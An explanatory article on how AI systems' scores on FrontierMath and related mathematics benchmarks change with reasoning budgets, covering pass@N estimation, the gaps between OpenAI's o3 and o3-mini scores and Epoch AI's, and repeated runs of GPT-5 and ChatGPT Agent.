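# Research-level mathematics benchmark scores as reasoning budgets grow

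## What the benchmarks measure and how a reasoning budget is spent

A mathematics benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems, usually by the percentage each system gets right. That percentage depends on how much computation the system may use. Current language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, in tokens (words or pieces of words). They tend to solve more hard problems when they are allowed to write more reasoning or try the same problem several times. A system's reasoning budget is the amount of tokens, money or working time it may use on one problem. How much a bigger budget improves scores on research-style mathematics, and whether the gains run out sooner there than on competition problems, depends on both the systems and the tests.

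### FrontierMath

Much of the evidence comes from FrontierMath, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, which cover most branches of modern mathematics. The current version has 338 problems, with 295 in a base set called Tiers 1–3 and 43 in a harder extension called Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch has published twelve as samples and keeps the rest private. A typical problem would take a researcher in the right field several hours. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* estimates that Tier 4 problems can take experts weeks.

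FrontierMath's difficulty tiers are rough. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* equates Tier 1 with undergraduate level, Tier 2 with graduate level and Tier 3 with research level, and gives their shares of the base set as 20%, 40% and 40%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* instead describes the hardest problems in the base set as being for an advanced graduate student, and counts only Tier 4 as research-level. "Research-style" is the safer term for all the problems, since each problem's author already knew the answer.

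A model answers by submitting a short Python function that takes no input and returns a mathematical object, often an integer or a symbolic expression. A program checks the object and awards one point or none. Nobody reads the reasoning, so a model can score by spotting a pattern that it could not prove. It is unlikely to score by luck, because the answers are typically large integers or complicated symbolic numbers. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) puts the score from random guessing at about 0%. This matters a lot when a system gets many tries, because on a multiple-choice question with four options, sixteen random guesses would include the right answer 99% of the time.

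The harness is the program that runs a model during a test, supplying tools, token limits and a way to submit answers. Epoch's current harness allows 1,000,000 tokens per problem, including both input and output. At 660,000 tokens, it forces the model to submit an answer in its next message. The model can run Python code any number of times, with libraries for symbolic algebra, number theory and graphs, but each run stops after 30 seconds and saves nothing for the next, which rules out long brute-force searches. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch raised the token budget tenfold on 13 November 2025 because models were increasingly exceeding the old one. On 12 June 2026, Epoch replaced the original problem set (v1) with a corrected one (v2) after addressing errors in 42% of problems, and scores on the two are not comparable.

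OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and builds some of the models that Epoch AI tests on it. Epoch explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the statements and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch conceded that many of the contributing mathematicians had not known this. Its contract barred it from disclosing the sponsorship without OpenAI's permission, which it obtained only after the benchmark's launch.

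Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the exact split in v1. OpenAI held the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, plus 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems with their solutions. If this access had helped OpenAI's models, they should do worse on problems whose solutions the company lacks. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 42% on the held-out part of Tiers 1–3 and 52% on the rest, but on Tier 4 it scored 55% on the held-out part and 25% on the rest. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. This is only mild reassurance, because with 53 held-out solutions in one set and 20 held-out problems in the other, only a large advantage would be detectable. The access matters less for comparing one model with itself at several budgets than for ranking companies, though a model that had been trained on a problem would need less budget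 to solve it, and its curve would look flatter than it should.

### Olympiad problems and open conjectures

Research-level problems contrast with olympiad problems, which are modelled on those of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, contestants face three problems a day for two days, with four and a half hours each day and no books, calculators or computers. The statements are short, and the mathematics is pre-university. Contestants write out full solutions, and coordinators score each from zero to seven against a marking scheme, so an incomplete proof can still earn points. Every problem is submitted to the organisers with a solution and is meant to be solvable by a gifted teenager in about ninety minutes. A solution of modest length therefore exists, and a system that keeps improving with a larger reasoning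 budget should eventually find it.

Open conjectures come with no such guarantee. The cleanest way to test AI systems on them is with Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) states 68 open conjectures in Lean, all posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A system must produce a Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation. Lean's kernel, a small core program, then verifies every step, so nobody needs to know the answer beforehand to grade the proof. A separate checker confirms that the submission proves exactly the stated conjecture and adds no extra axioms. A result could still be wrong because of a bug in Lean, a risk that *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) treats as real but very unlikely to matter, or because somebody mistranslated the conjecture into Lean.

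Writing a proof that Lean can check takes a lot of work. When an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance problem, the proof in ordinary mathematical prose ran to 18 pages. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the Lean library lacked a deep theorem that the prose proof could cite. Part of any reasoning budget on a Lean benchmark therefore goes into translating mathematics into Lean, and a failed attempt may still contain a correct idea.

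Older benchmarks of open problems avoid formal proof by asking for an object that a computer can check, such as a graph or a polynomial, but that object may not exist. FrontierMath: Open Problems, one such benchmark, estimates that 10–40% of its problems have no solution of the required form, so the highest possible score is unknown. Under Adamczewski and Bloom's rules, a false conjecture is still a solvable task because the system can disprove it. Only a statement that can be neither proved nor refuted from Lean's axioms would be unsolvable however large the reasoning budget.

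Grading also limits which experiments are feasible. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a recent round of First Proof, a set of ten solved but unpublished research problems, in which thirty referees read 39 written submissions from four AI systems. With 32 attempts instead of one, the referees would have had over a thousand proofs to read. Automatic checking makes it practical to measure a score at many budgets.

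### Ways to spend more

The simplest control is the effort setting, which tells a model how long to think before it answers. OpenAI's developer guide lists values from none through low, medium, high and xhigh to max, though not every model accepts all of them. Anthropic's models have a similar scale, and Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes effort as "soft guidance" that does not guarantee any number of tokens. Two models at the same setting may therefore use very different numbers of tokens, and one model will use more on a hard problem than on an easy one. A chart of scores against effort settings has no proper horizontal scale unless someone also recorded the tokens used.

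Companies also sell high-compute modes, such as 2025's GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy, which cost more and use much more computation per answer. In OpenAI's newer models, users set pro mode separately from effort and can combine it with any effort setting the model supports. OpenAI bills for all the work that went into the final answer. When Epoch AI first tested the three 2025 systems on Tier 4, it had to type the problems into the companies' web apps and grade the answers by hand, so it had no token counts to go with the scores.

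Raising the token limit in the harness helps only where the limit was cutting the model off. A model that stops after 200,000 tokens, without an answer or with a wrong one, will do the same under a limit of a million.

A reasoning budget can be split over several independent attempts (parallel spending) or put into one long attempt (serial spending). A long attempt can build on its partial results, but it can also use up the budget on a bad idea, while a fresh attempt starts without either. Teams of agents combine the two kinds of spending. In the harness for FrontierMath Erdős, a model can hand parts of the work to subagents, keep notes in a persistent memory and check how much of its budget remains. Adamczewski and Bloom cap each attempt at $300 and 72 hours of working time. Neither limit converts neatly into tokens, because prices differ between models and several agents working at once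 use more tokens per hour than one.

### Counting repeated attempts

Studies in this literature often report two measures. Pass@1 is the share of problems a system solves in a single attempt, and pass@N is the share it solves at least once in N independent attempts. The usual way of calculating pass@N comes from research on code-writing models. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that their model Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100 samples.

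Suppose a single attempt at problem i succeeds with probability pᵢ. Then N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − pᵢ)^N, and pass@N is the average, over all M problems in the set, of the chance that they do not all fail. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) sets out the model in this form:

pass@N = (1/M) · Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N]

Nobody knows the true pᵢ. The obvious remedy is to run the system n times, count the c correct runs and put c/n in place of pᵢ, but this gives answers that are too low on average, because the formula curves downward as a function of pᵢ. Chen and colleagues instead ask what fraction of all possible groups of N runs, drawn from the n recorded ones, contains at least one success:

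estimate for one problem = 1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If two of ten runs are correct, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five runs contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 196/252, or 78%. Using c/n = 0.2 as each run's chance of success would have given 67%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists two conditions for the estimator: the runs must be independent, and n should be reasonably large compared with N. With 32 runs and N = 32, each problem counts as solved if any run is correct and unsolved otherwise.

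Pass@N reflects what a user would get only if the user can pick out a correct attempt. Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters. A fine-tuned version of Codex solved 37.7% of problems with one sample. With a hundred samples, it solved 77.5% when they used the official tests to pick one that worked, but only 44.5% when they picked the sample to which the model assigned the highest average probability. Most of the gain depended on having the tests. On FrontierMath, the grader has the answer key but an ordinary user would not, so a high pass@N shows that the right answer often appeared among the attempts, but not that the system could identify it. With Lean, anyone can run the checker, so one success in a hundred attempts is enough to give the user a finished proof.

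Human scores shift in the same way. Epoch AI gave eight teams of mathematicians and strong students 4.5 hours on 23 FrontierMath questions. The average team solved 19% of the questions, but about 35% were solved by at least one team. The ever-solved share is a looser version of pass@N that counts the fraction of problems any model has solved in any recorded run. It is useful for judging which problems models may be able to solve, but it isn't tied to a fixed budget and can only rise as people make more runs.

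### Two meanings of "saturates earlier"

A claim that research problems saturate earlier than olympiad problems could mean that the score flattens at a smaller budget or at a lower level. One can be true without the other, as a constructed example shows. In set A, every problem has p = 0.5. In set B, half the problems have p = 0.1 and the other half have p = 0.

| Attempts (N) | Pass@N, set A | Pass@N, set B |
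|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 75% | 9.5% |
| 4 | 94% | 17% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 28% |
| 16 | 100% | 41% |
| 32 | 100% | 48% |
| 64 | 100% | 50% |

Set A reaches its plateau, where more budget adds almost nothing, by the eighth attempt. Set B is still in the middle of its climb at that point, and going from 8 to 16 attempts adds 12 points, more than any other doubling. Yet set B will never pass 50%. Set A therefore saturates at a smaller budget than set B, but at a higher score. An evaluator who stopped at four attempts would see B at 17% and might call it hopeless. One who stopped at sixteen would see two successive doublings add 11 and 12 points and might report log-linear growth, meaning that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of points. That report would be wrong about larger budgets, because later doublings add less.

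These curves depend on a system's reach, meaning which problems it can solve at all, and its reliability, meaning how often it solves the problems within reach. On Set A, the system has full reach and middling reliability, so a few retries compensate for the failures. On Set B, it can solve only half the problems, and those unreliably. Retries can compensate for the poor reliability but not the limited reach. Problems in real sets vary widely in how likely they are to be solved, which is why measured pass@N curves bend.

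Telling p = 0 from a small p is harder than it looks from the table. If a system fails a problem 32 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 9%, since a system with that rate would fail all 32 attempts about one time in twenty. In a crude model from Epoch AI, a solution needs ten steps and the system gets each right half the time. The system would then need 709 attempts for an even chance of one success. Epoch would still count such a problem as within reach, though few evaluators would pay for that many attempts.

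### How coarse small sets are

Sets of very hard problems are small because each problem takes experts so much work. On the 48 private Tier 4 problems of v1, one problem is worth 2.1 percentage points. The standard error of a score, the typical distance between it and the score on a much larger set of similar problems, is √(s(1 − s)/M) for a score s on M problems. For a score near 40% on 48 problems, the standard error is about 7 points, so a 95% interval extends roughly 14 points either way. On the 290 private problems of Tiers 1–3, the standard error is just under 3 points. These estimates are consistent with the error bars Epoch AI reported for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 38% ± 3% on Tiers 1–3 and 19% ± 6% on Tier 4. An IMO paper is coarser still, because each of its six problems carries a sixth of the marks.

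Running a model ten times averages out the luck of individual attempts, but the set still has only 48 problems. Repeated runs can give a precise estimate of how the model does on these particular problems, but not of how it would do on research mathematics in general.

Comparing one model at two budgets on the same problems gives a more precise estimate of the gain, because problems that are too hard at both budgets drop out of the comparison. Suppose a model solves 15 of the 48 problems at a small budget and 19 at a large one, solving six new problems but failing two it had solved before. The gain is 8.3 points. If the two scores came from separate sets of problems, the standard error of the difference would be nearly 10 points. Pairing reduces it to about 6. The gain is still less than one and a half standard errors from zero, so chance alone could easily produce it.

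## OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini on FrontierMath, 2024–2025

When FrontierMath appeared in November 2024, models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini scored below 2% (Fortune, 2025), or at most three problems in a set of 180. A month later, OpenAI previewed a new reasoning model, o3, with a score just over 25%. All scores in this section predate the benchmark's 2026 correction, so faulty problems probably lowered them somewhat, but none was close to the highest score possible.

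### The o3 announcement and its re-measurement

OpenAI disclosed little about how much computation o3 had used. According to Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said during the launch livestream that the model got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to during training. Chen's phrase indicates a large budget but doesn't specify the number of tokens, attempts or dollars.

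According to Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini announcements each included one score of 10% or less and another of 25% or more. Glazer wrote this in a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an early 2025 essay by David Matolcsi, a former IMO silver medallist. Epoch did not know what caused the difference. Glazer's possible explanations were very large amounts of computation, tools, a better harness and majority voting, in which a system answers many times and submits the most common answer.

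OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. On 18 April, Epoch published its own result of about 10%, as reported in *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025). This was fifteen points below the headline figure but in line with the lower score from December. However, Epoch used 290 problems, while OpenAI had probably used an earlier set of 180.

### o3-mini with eight attempts, and with Python

OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper model than o3, on 31 January 2025, between the two o3 results. It had three effort settings. Its FrontierMath results are more useful than o3's for studying reasoning budgets because OpenAI tested it under several conditions. At high effort and without tools, o3-mini solved about 9% of problems on the first attempt. With eight attempts per problem, it solved 20% at least once. When OpenAI told it to use a Python tool, it solved over 32% on the first attempt, though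 OpenAI (2025) called this figure provisional. Epoch's test of o3-mini at high effort gave 11%.

| Model | Tester | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, December 2024 preview | OpenAI | "Aggressive" computation, amount undisclosed | just over 25% |
| o3-mini (high) | OpenAI | No tools, one attempt | about 9% |
| o3-mini (high) | OpenAI | No tools, eight attempts | 20% |
| o3-mini (high) | OpenAI | Python tool, one attempt | over 32% |
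| o3-mini (high) | Epoch AI | Epoch's harness, which includes Python | 11% |
| o3, public release | Epoch AI | Epoch's harness, which includes Python | about 10% |
| o3 (high), public release | OpenAI | Python tool only, published August 2025 | 15.8% |

Without tools, o3-mini's score rose by 11 points between one attempt and eight, an average of about 3.7 points for each of the three doublings. If the gains had continued at that rate, it would have needed about 77 attempts to match the 32% it got in a single attempt with Python. The single-attempt result is also more useful, since nobody has to pick the right answer out of eight.

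However, there is no good reason to assume that the rate would have held, because very different curves fit o3-mini's scores of 9% on one attempt and 20% on eight. Suppose the model had a 45% chance per attempt on a fifth of the problems and no chance on the others. It would match both scores, then stay at 20% however many more attempts it made. If it instead solved 7.3% of the problems every time and had a 1.8% chance per attempt on each of the rest, its scores at one and eight attempts would be practically the same, but it would reach about 71% with 64. The chance of success must have varied between problems, because a model with a 9% chance on every problem would have solved 53% of them within eight attempts. Finding out where the curve bends takes many more attempts, such as the 32 runs that Epoch later made with GPT-5.

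### Candidate explanations for the gaps

Epoch AI did not run OpenAI's tests and had only partial knowledge of how OpenAI ran them. It suggested that its own scores might be lower because OpenAI used a more powerful internal harness, more computation, or different problems. For o3, Epoch's score might also be lower because the model OpenAI released was not the one it had demonstrated.

Unless Epoch rewrote many problems between the two tests, the choice of problems cannot explain the whole gap between OpenAI's 32% for o3-mini and Epoch's 11%. OpenAI probably used the 180 problems that existed on 26 November 2024, while Epoch used the 290 private problems of February 2025. The scores therefore correspond to about 58 and 32 problems solved. If all the older problems were in the newer set unchanged, and o3-mini failed every problem added since, it would still have scored 20% on the 290. Epoch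 keeps ten public problems out of that set, and if all ten were among the 58 solved, the score would have been 17%. Even that is above Epoch's 11%, which has a standard error of just under two points. The new problems would have to be implausibly hard to explain even half the gap.

The same calculation is less decisive for o3. Its 25% corresponds to 45 solved problems, which would give 16% on the larger set, or 12% if all ten public problems were among those solved. Twelve percent is within the error of Epoch's result. Reaching it requires the most extreme assumptions at every step, but it is arithmetically possible.

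Python alone does not explain o3-mini's jump to 32% either. Epoch's harness also let the model run Python, and it scored 11%, barely above the 9% that OpenAI got without tools. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) later reported that the released o3 scored 15.8% at high effort with only a Python tool. This is about half of what the smaller o3-mini had scored in January under a similar description, although the two models were about level in Epoch's tests. Either the January run had some advantage besides Python, or its problems were much easier for the model.

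Glazer had seen evidence of such an advantage. Epoch had the reasoning traces from the high-scoring o3-mini run, and he described them as extremely long. He said the model caught its own errors, backtracked, and continued until it found a solution it was confident in. He was also fairly sure that no publicly available version of the model could reach that level of performance. His account is the best evidence that the reasoning budget mattered, because it is based on the run itself and describes how extra tokens could produce correct answers. Matolcsi had expected otherwise. In his own tests, o3-mini seemed to go in circles, and thinking beyond a certain point had not helped it produce good proofs. He called Glazer's observation "an interesting update" in favour of scaling up computation when answering.

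Traces of that kind would have been hard to reproduce in Epoch's harness, which had a limit of about 100,000 tokens per problem before the tenfold increase of November 2025. It is unknown whether o3-mini often reached that limit and would have benefited from a higher one.

For o3-mini, the evidence suggests that computation and the harness explain the score difference better than the problems or Python do, but it doesn't show how much each of the first two contributed. A harness that makes a model check its work also makes it use more tokens. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have had to run the same harness at two budgets and publish the token counts.

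### A different o3

The o3 that OpenAI released to the public was a different model from the one it previewed in December. OpenAI confirmed this to the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on abstract puzzles and had tested both versions. OpenAI also confirmed that the released product did not offer the level of computation available to the preview. Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI researcher, said the company had optimised the released version for cost, speed and real-world use, and that its benchmark results might differ as a result.

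ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the preview version of o3 scored 76% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in a low-compute configuration and 88% once the foundation lifted the compute limits. The released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. ARC Prize tested both versions on the same benchmark, so the gap isn't due to different problems or another laboratory's harness. It may reflect training as well as compute, because the preview's training data included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, while OpenAI did not train the released model directly on it. The preview's rise from 76% to 88% is a cleaner measure of the effect of compute, and it is much smaller than the drop between versions.

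At high effort, the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, so the foundation left that setting off its leaderboard. Answers returned earlier were more often right, and wrong answers tended to use more tokens. On puzzles that o3 solved at both medium and high effort, high effort used more tokens to reach the same answer. Long reasoning is therefore partly a result of problem difficulty, and someone who compared long and short answers within a single run could wrongly conclude that thinking longer makes a model worse.

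OpenAI's August figure suggests that more than half of the gap between OpenAI's preview score for o3 on FrontierMath and Epoch's score arose before Epoch's harness was involved. The score fell by about nine points, from 25% to 15.8%, between OpenAI's tests of the preview and the released model, and by about six more in Epoch's test of the released model. The first drop combines a different model with less computation, and possibly different problems, since the August table does not identify the set. The second could come from the harness, the token limit or the problems.

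### The score on the hardest tier

OpenAI also published a result for o3-mini that bothered people who knew the benchmark. With the Python tool, the model solved 32% of all problems and more than 28% of those in Tier 3, the hardest tier. If Tier 3 made up 40% of the problems, as in Epoch's later description of the base set, the model must have solved about 35% of the two easier tiers combined. A model that fails about two-thirds of the undergraduate and graduate problems should not solve more than a quarter of the research-level ones, if the tier names are accurate.

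Epoch, by contrast, found that o3-mini at medium effort solved Tier 1 problems much more often than those in Tiers 2 and 3. In Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back*, Glazer reports that about 40% of the problems Epoch had seen models solve came from Tier 1, 50% from Tier 2 and 10% from Tier 3. The tiers make up 20%, 40% and 40% of the set, so models solved Tier 1 problems eight times as often as Tier 3 problems. A model with that profile and an overall score of 32% would solve about 8% of Tier 3, or six problems out of roughly 72, while OpenAI's figure implies twenty. The gap is too large to be due to chance, although Glazer's breakdown pools several models and probably reflects smaller budgets.

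Many problems in the easy tiers remained unsolved. If the model had already solved all the easy problems it could, a larger budget could have narrowed the gap between tiers by improving its results on the hard ones. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, which makes some readers suspicious of any surprising score, but these figures don't test whether that access had an effect.

Matolcsi thought the tiers were a poor guide to which problems are hard for models. He partly blamed the answer format because, in his experience selecting contest problems, it is surprisingly hard to write creative ones with numerical answers. He compared FrontierMath to the AIME, an American school contest with integer answers, where the main idea is usually familiar and the difficulty lies in calculating correctly. OpenAI reported that o3-mini (high) scored 83.6% on the 2024 AIME. Yet Matolcsi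 knew of no recent IMO problem that the model could solve, and it repeatedly failed a Hungarian competition problem that four ninth-graders and an eighth-grader had solved. He guessed that a similar share of problems in every tier needed no real idea, however much background knowledge they required. Glazer's observation that most Tier 3 "solutions" came from heuristic shortcuts rather than genuine understanding fits that guess.

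Glazer had taken o3's 25% on FrontierMath as a sign that it would easily win gold at the IMO, but in early 2025 o3-mini was doing better on FrontierMath than on olympiad proofs. The level of mathematics in a problem was evidently a bad predictor of whether the model could solve it. Matolcsi therefore could not say whether a rise from 30% to 60% would mean that a model was finding ideas it had missed before or only solving more of the problems that needed none. The same uncertainty applies to gains from a larger reasoning budget, and OpenAI's total scores for o3-mini are not enough to resolve it.

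## Thirty-two runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3

OpenAI's scores for o3-mini at one and eight attempts were too few to show where the curve bends. In October 2025, Epoch AI published results from 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems of Tiers 1–3, in their uncorrected v1 form. Some earlier evidence suggested that pass@N grows log-linearly. Such growth has no upper limit, so if it held on FrontierMath, enough retries would solve nearly every problem.

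Epoch gave GPT-5 a limit of 1,000,000 tokens per problem, ten times its usual limit at the time, and the model never reached it. GPT-5 ran at medium reasoning effort because a bug in Epoch's evaluation software prevented Epoch from using the high setting, as it had intended.

| Attempts (N) | Pass@N | Problems solved | Gain from the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 85 | – |
| 2 | 35% | 101 | 5.4 points |
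| 4 | 39% | 114 | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 43% | 123 | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 45% | 130 | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 46% | 134 | 1.5 points |

GPT-5 gained less each time the number of attempts doubled. The last doubling, from 16 to 32 attempts, yielded only four more solved problems. If every doubling had added 5.4 points, GPT-5 would have reached 56% by the 32nd attempt and solved the whole set after about 9,000.

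On average, each gain was about one point smaller than the one before. Epoch extended that trend, which adds half a point at 64 attempts and nothing after that, and guessed that GPT-5's pass@N would stop below 50%. The trend cannot be exactly right, because pass@N keeps rising as long as any unsolved problem has some chance of success. An equally simple rule is that each gain is a fixed fraction of the previous one, about 73% in these data. Under that rule, pass@N would rise four more points, to a cap of about 50%, so the choice of rule makes little difference for GPT-5. Epoch noted that it could not rule out very slow growth without limit.

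### The token limit and the effort setting

Epoch also had single runs of GPT-5 with different token limits and effort settings. At medium effort, GPT-5 scored 25% with the old limit of 100,000 tokens, which it exceeded on 3% of problems, and 29% with ten times that limit. At high effort with the old limit, it scored 27%. Both gains are smaller than the 5.4 points from a second attempt graded with the answer key.

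They are also close to what luck alone could produce. For a problem that GPT-5 solves with probability p, a second attempt adds p(1 − p) to the expected score, which is also the variance of one attempt's result. The first doubling raised the score by 0.054, so p(1 − p) averages 0.054 over the benchmark. The standard deviation of one run's score is then √(0.054/290), or 1.4 points, and that of the difference between two runs is 1.9 points. Two runs of GPT-5 at the same setting would often differ by as much as the scores at medium and high effort do.

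The four-point gain with the higher token limit is harder to dismiss, but it is slightly larger than the extra tokens would easily explain. The old limit had cut GPT-5 off on only 3% of problems, so the model would have had to solve practically all of those to account for the gain. The rest may be due to chance. The model may also have worked differently on problems it would have finished anyway, because Epoch AI's prompt states how many tokens it has.

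### Why the curve bends

On any single problem, the chance of failing every attempt falls exponentially with N. The curve for the whole benchmark depends on how p varies across problems. Doubling the number of attempts helps most when there is a 50% chance that GPT-5 has already solved the problem. It helps little when GPT-5 has almost certainly solved the problem already or has almost no chance of solving it. Going from one attempt to two therefore helps most on problems where p is about 50%, and going from 16 to 32 helps most where p is about 4%.

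Log-linear growth would require as many problems that GPT-5 solves in 2% to 4% of runs as problems it solves in 4% to 8%, and so on for lower rates. GPT-5 was running out of problems at the lower rates, and the five doublings from 1 to 32 runs added 16, 13, 9, 7 and 4 solved problems.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that, for large N, the unsolved share shrinks like N^(−b) if the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b − 1) for some positive b. That is much slower than exponential, even though the chance of failure on each problem falls exponentially. They confirmed both patterns with small language models on 128 problems from MATH, a set of school competition problems. If there are hardly any problems near p = 0, the unsolved share falls faster than any power of N, as *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) also proves.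 This would apply to a system with a fair chance on every olympiad problem, which would solve most of the set within a few retries.

Both results assume that every problem has some chance of being solved. If a share z of the problems has p = 0, the unsolved share becomes z + c·N^(−b), where c is a constant. Each doubling of N then gains 2^(−b) times as much as the one before, so the fixed-fraction rule follows from this model.

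Estimating z from a short curve is risky. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that the values of pass@N all come from the same runs, so they are not independent. A component that decays quickly can also hide the slower one that determines the curve at large N. They recommend estimating the spread of p directly from the number of successes on each problem, using a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), and making extra attempts at the hardest problems.

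Their model assumes that every problem has some chance of being solved, and GPT-5's results fit that assumption poorly. With a beta distribution fitted to its scores at one and 32 attempts, the last two doublings of attempts would add about 3 points each, but they actually added 2.1 and 1.5. The real curve flattens faster, as it would if GPT-5 had little or no chance of solving a group of the problems. Some of these problems may have had faulty reference answers, in which case no amount of reasoning could get them right.

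### What 132 failures can show

To check for late successes, Epoch randomly drew ten problems that GPT-5 had failed in all 32 runs and ran it 100 more times on each. GPT-5 solved none of them. For each problem, the 100 extra failures lower the highest plausible success rate from about 9% to about 2.2%.

A rate far below 2% can still mean that the model has the necessary skills. In Epoch's ten-step model, with an even chance of getting each step right, an attempt succeeds with probability (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand. Changing the chance per step has a large effect:

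| Chance per step | Chance per attempt | Attempts for an even chance of a success | Chance of 132 failures in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.01% | about 6,600 | 99% |
| 50% | 0.1% | about 709 | 88% |
| 60% | 0.6% | about 114 | 45% |
| 70% | 2.8% | about 24 | 2% |
| 80% | 10.7% | about 6 | almost zero |

If all ten problems had been of the 50% kind, GPT-5 would still have had a 38% chance of failing all 1,000 additional attempts. The check therefore cannot distinguish problems GPT-5 will never solve from ones it would solve once in a thousand tries, as Epoch acknowledged.

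The ten-problem sample is also a weak test of how many more problems GPT-5 could solve. Epoch concluded that there was no "gold mine" of problems that GPT-5 would solve if it had 100 more chances. But if GPT-5 would certainly have solved a quarter of the pool within 100 more attempts, a random draw of ten would still have missed all of those problems about one time in twenty, and solving them would have added about 11 points to the score. Epoch also drew only from the 125 problems that no model had ever solved. This left out the 31 problems that other models had solved and GPT-5 had not, on which more attempts were most likely to succeed. The curve is better evidence for a cap near 50% than the ten problems are.

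The ten-step model also shows why a modest improvement in the AI model can help more than a great many retries. Raising the chance of success per step from 50% to 60% cuts the number of attempts needed for an even chance of solving the problem from 709 to 114. Using compute serially could help even more. An independent attempt succeeds only if all ten steps are right, but an AI model that could recognise a failed step and redo it would need an average of only twenty tries at individual steps, even with a 50% chance per step.

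The steps in real problems are neither equally hard nor independent. In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki used the AI tool Claude Code to help analyse eleven runs of an unnamed model on a seven-step Tier 4 problem he had written. He reports that all eleven runs made at least some progress on the first two steps, but only one completed the seventh and got the right answer. That run was also the only one to complete the third and fifth steps. If the steps had been independent, their separate completion rates would imply one success in about 93,000 attempts, but one of the eleven runs succeeded. A single problem is weak evidence, but it suggests that one insight can be enough to complete several steps. Where that happens, the ten-step model makes problems look harder to solve than they are.

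### ChatGPT Agent's sixteen runs

Epoch had a second long series of runs, from ChatGPT Agent, a product OpenAI launched in July 2025 that can browse the web and use a computer terminal. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) reports an average score of 27.4% over 16 attempts, with a limit of 128,000 tokens per answer. OpenAI ran the agent and Epoch graded the answers.

| Attempts (N) | ChatGPT Agent, pass@N | Problems solved by ChatGPT Agent | Problems solved by GPT-5 |
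|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 80 | 85 |
| 2 | 34% | 99 | 101 |
| 4 | 40% | 117 | 114 |
| 8 | 45% | 130 | 123 |
| 16 | 49% | 142 | 130 |

The agent solved fewer problems than GPT-5 on a single attempt but more with four or more attempts. It was also less consistent. An average run of the agent solved 56% of the problems it solved at least once in sixteen runs, compared with 65% for GPT-5. GPT-5 would therefore look better in a single-attempt comparison, even though the agent is the better choice for anyone who can run sixteen attempts and check the answers.

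The agent also solved 14 problems that no other model had solved. Epoch AI credited web search, which no other system in its comparison had. Some FrontierMath problems require adapting obscure results that a search can find, though none can be solved by lookup alone. Epoch considers allowing search fair because the problems are private and mathematicians consult papers too.

Search is a plausible explanation, but the agent also had a terminal, whereas Epoch's harness allows only short Python runs. Another difference is that OpenAI ran the tests itself and had most of the solutions. Epoch's collection included no runs of the same agent without a browser, which would have isolated the effect of search.

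OpenAI's launch post gives some idea of how much of such a gain might remain for a user who has no answer key. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions in many subjects, the agent scored 41.6% with one attempt. The score rose to 44.4% when the agent made up to eight attempts and OpenAI used the answer with the highest self-reported confidence. On FrontierMath, eight attempts raised pass@N from 27% to 45%, but pass@N counts a problem as solved if any attempt matches the answer key. The two benchmarks are too different for a direct comparison.

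### The ever-solved share and its estimated cap

Epoch then combined all 127 FrontierMath runs it had. Of the 290 problems, 165 (57%) were solved in at least one run, and the share was higher in the easier tiers.

| Group of runs | Runs | Solved at least once | Solved only in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | 16 | 49% | 14 problems |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 32 | 46% | 1 problem |
| Various models on Epoch's benchmarking hub | 52 | 37% | 7 problems |
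| o4-mini | 20 | 33% | 1 problem |
| Miscellaneous experiments | 6 | 33% | 0 problems |
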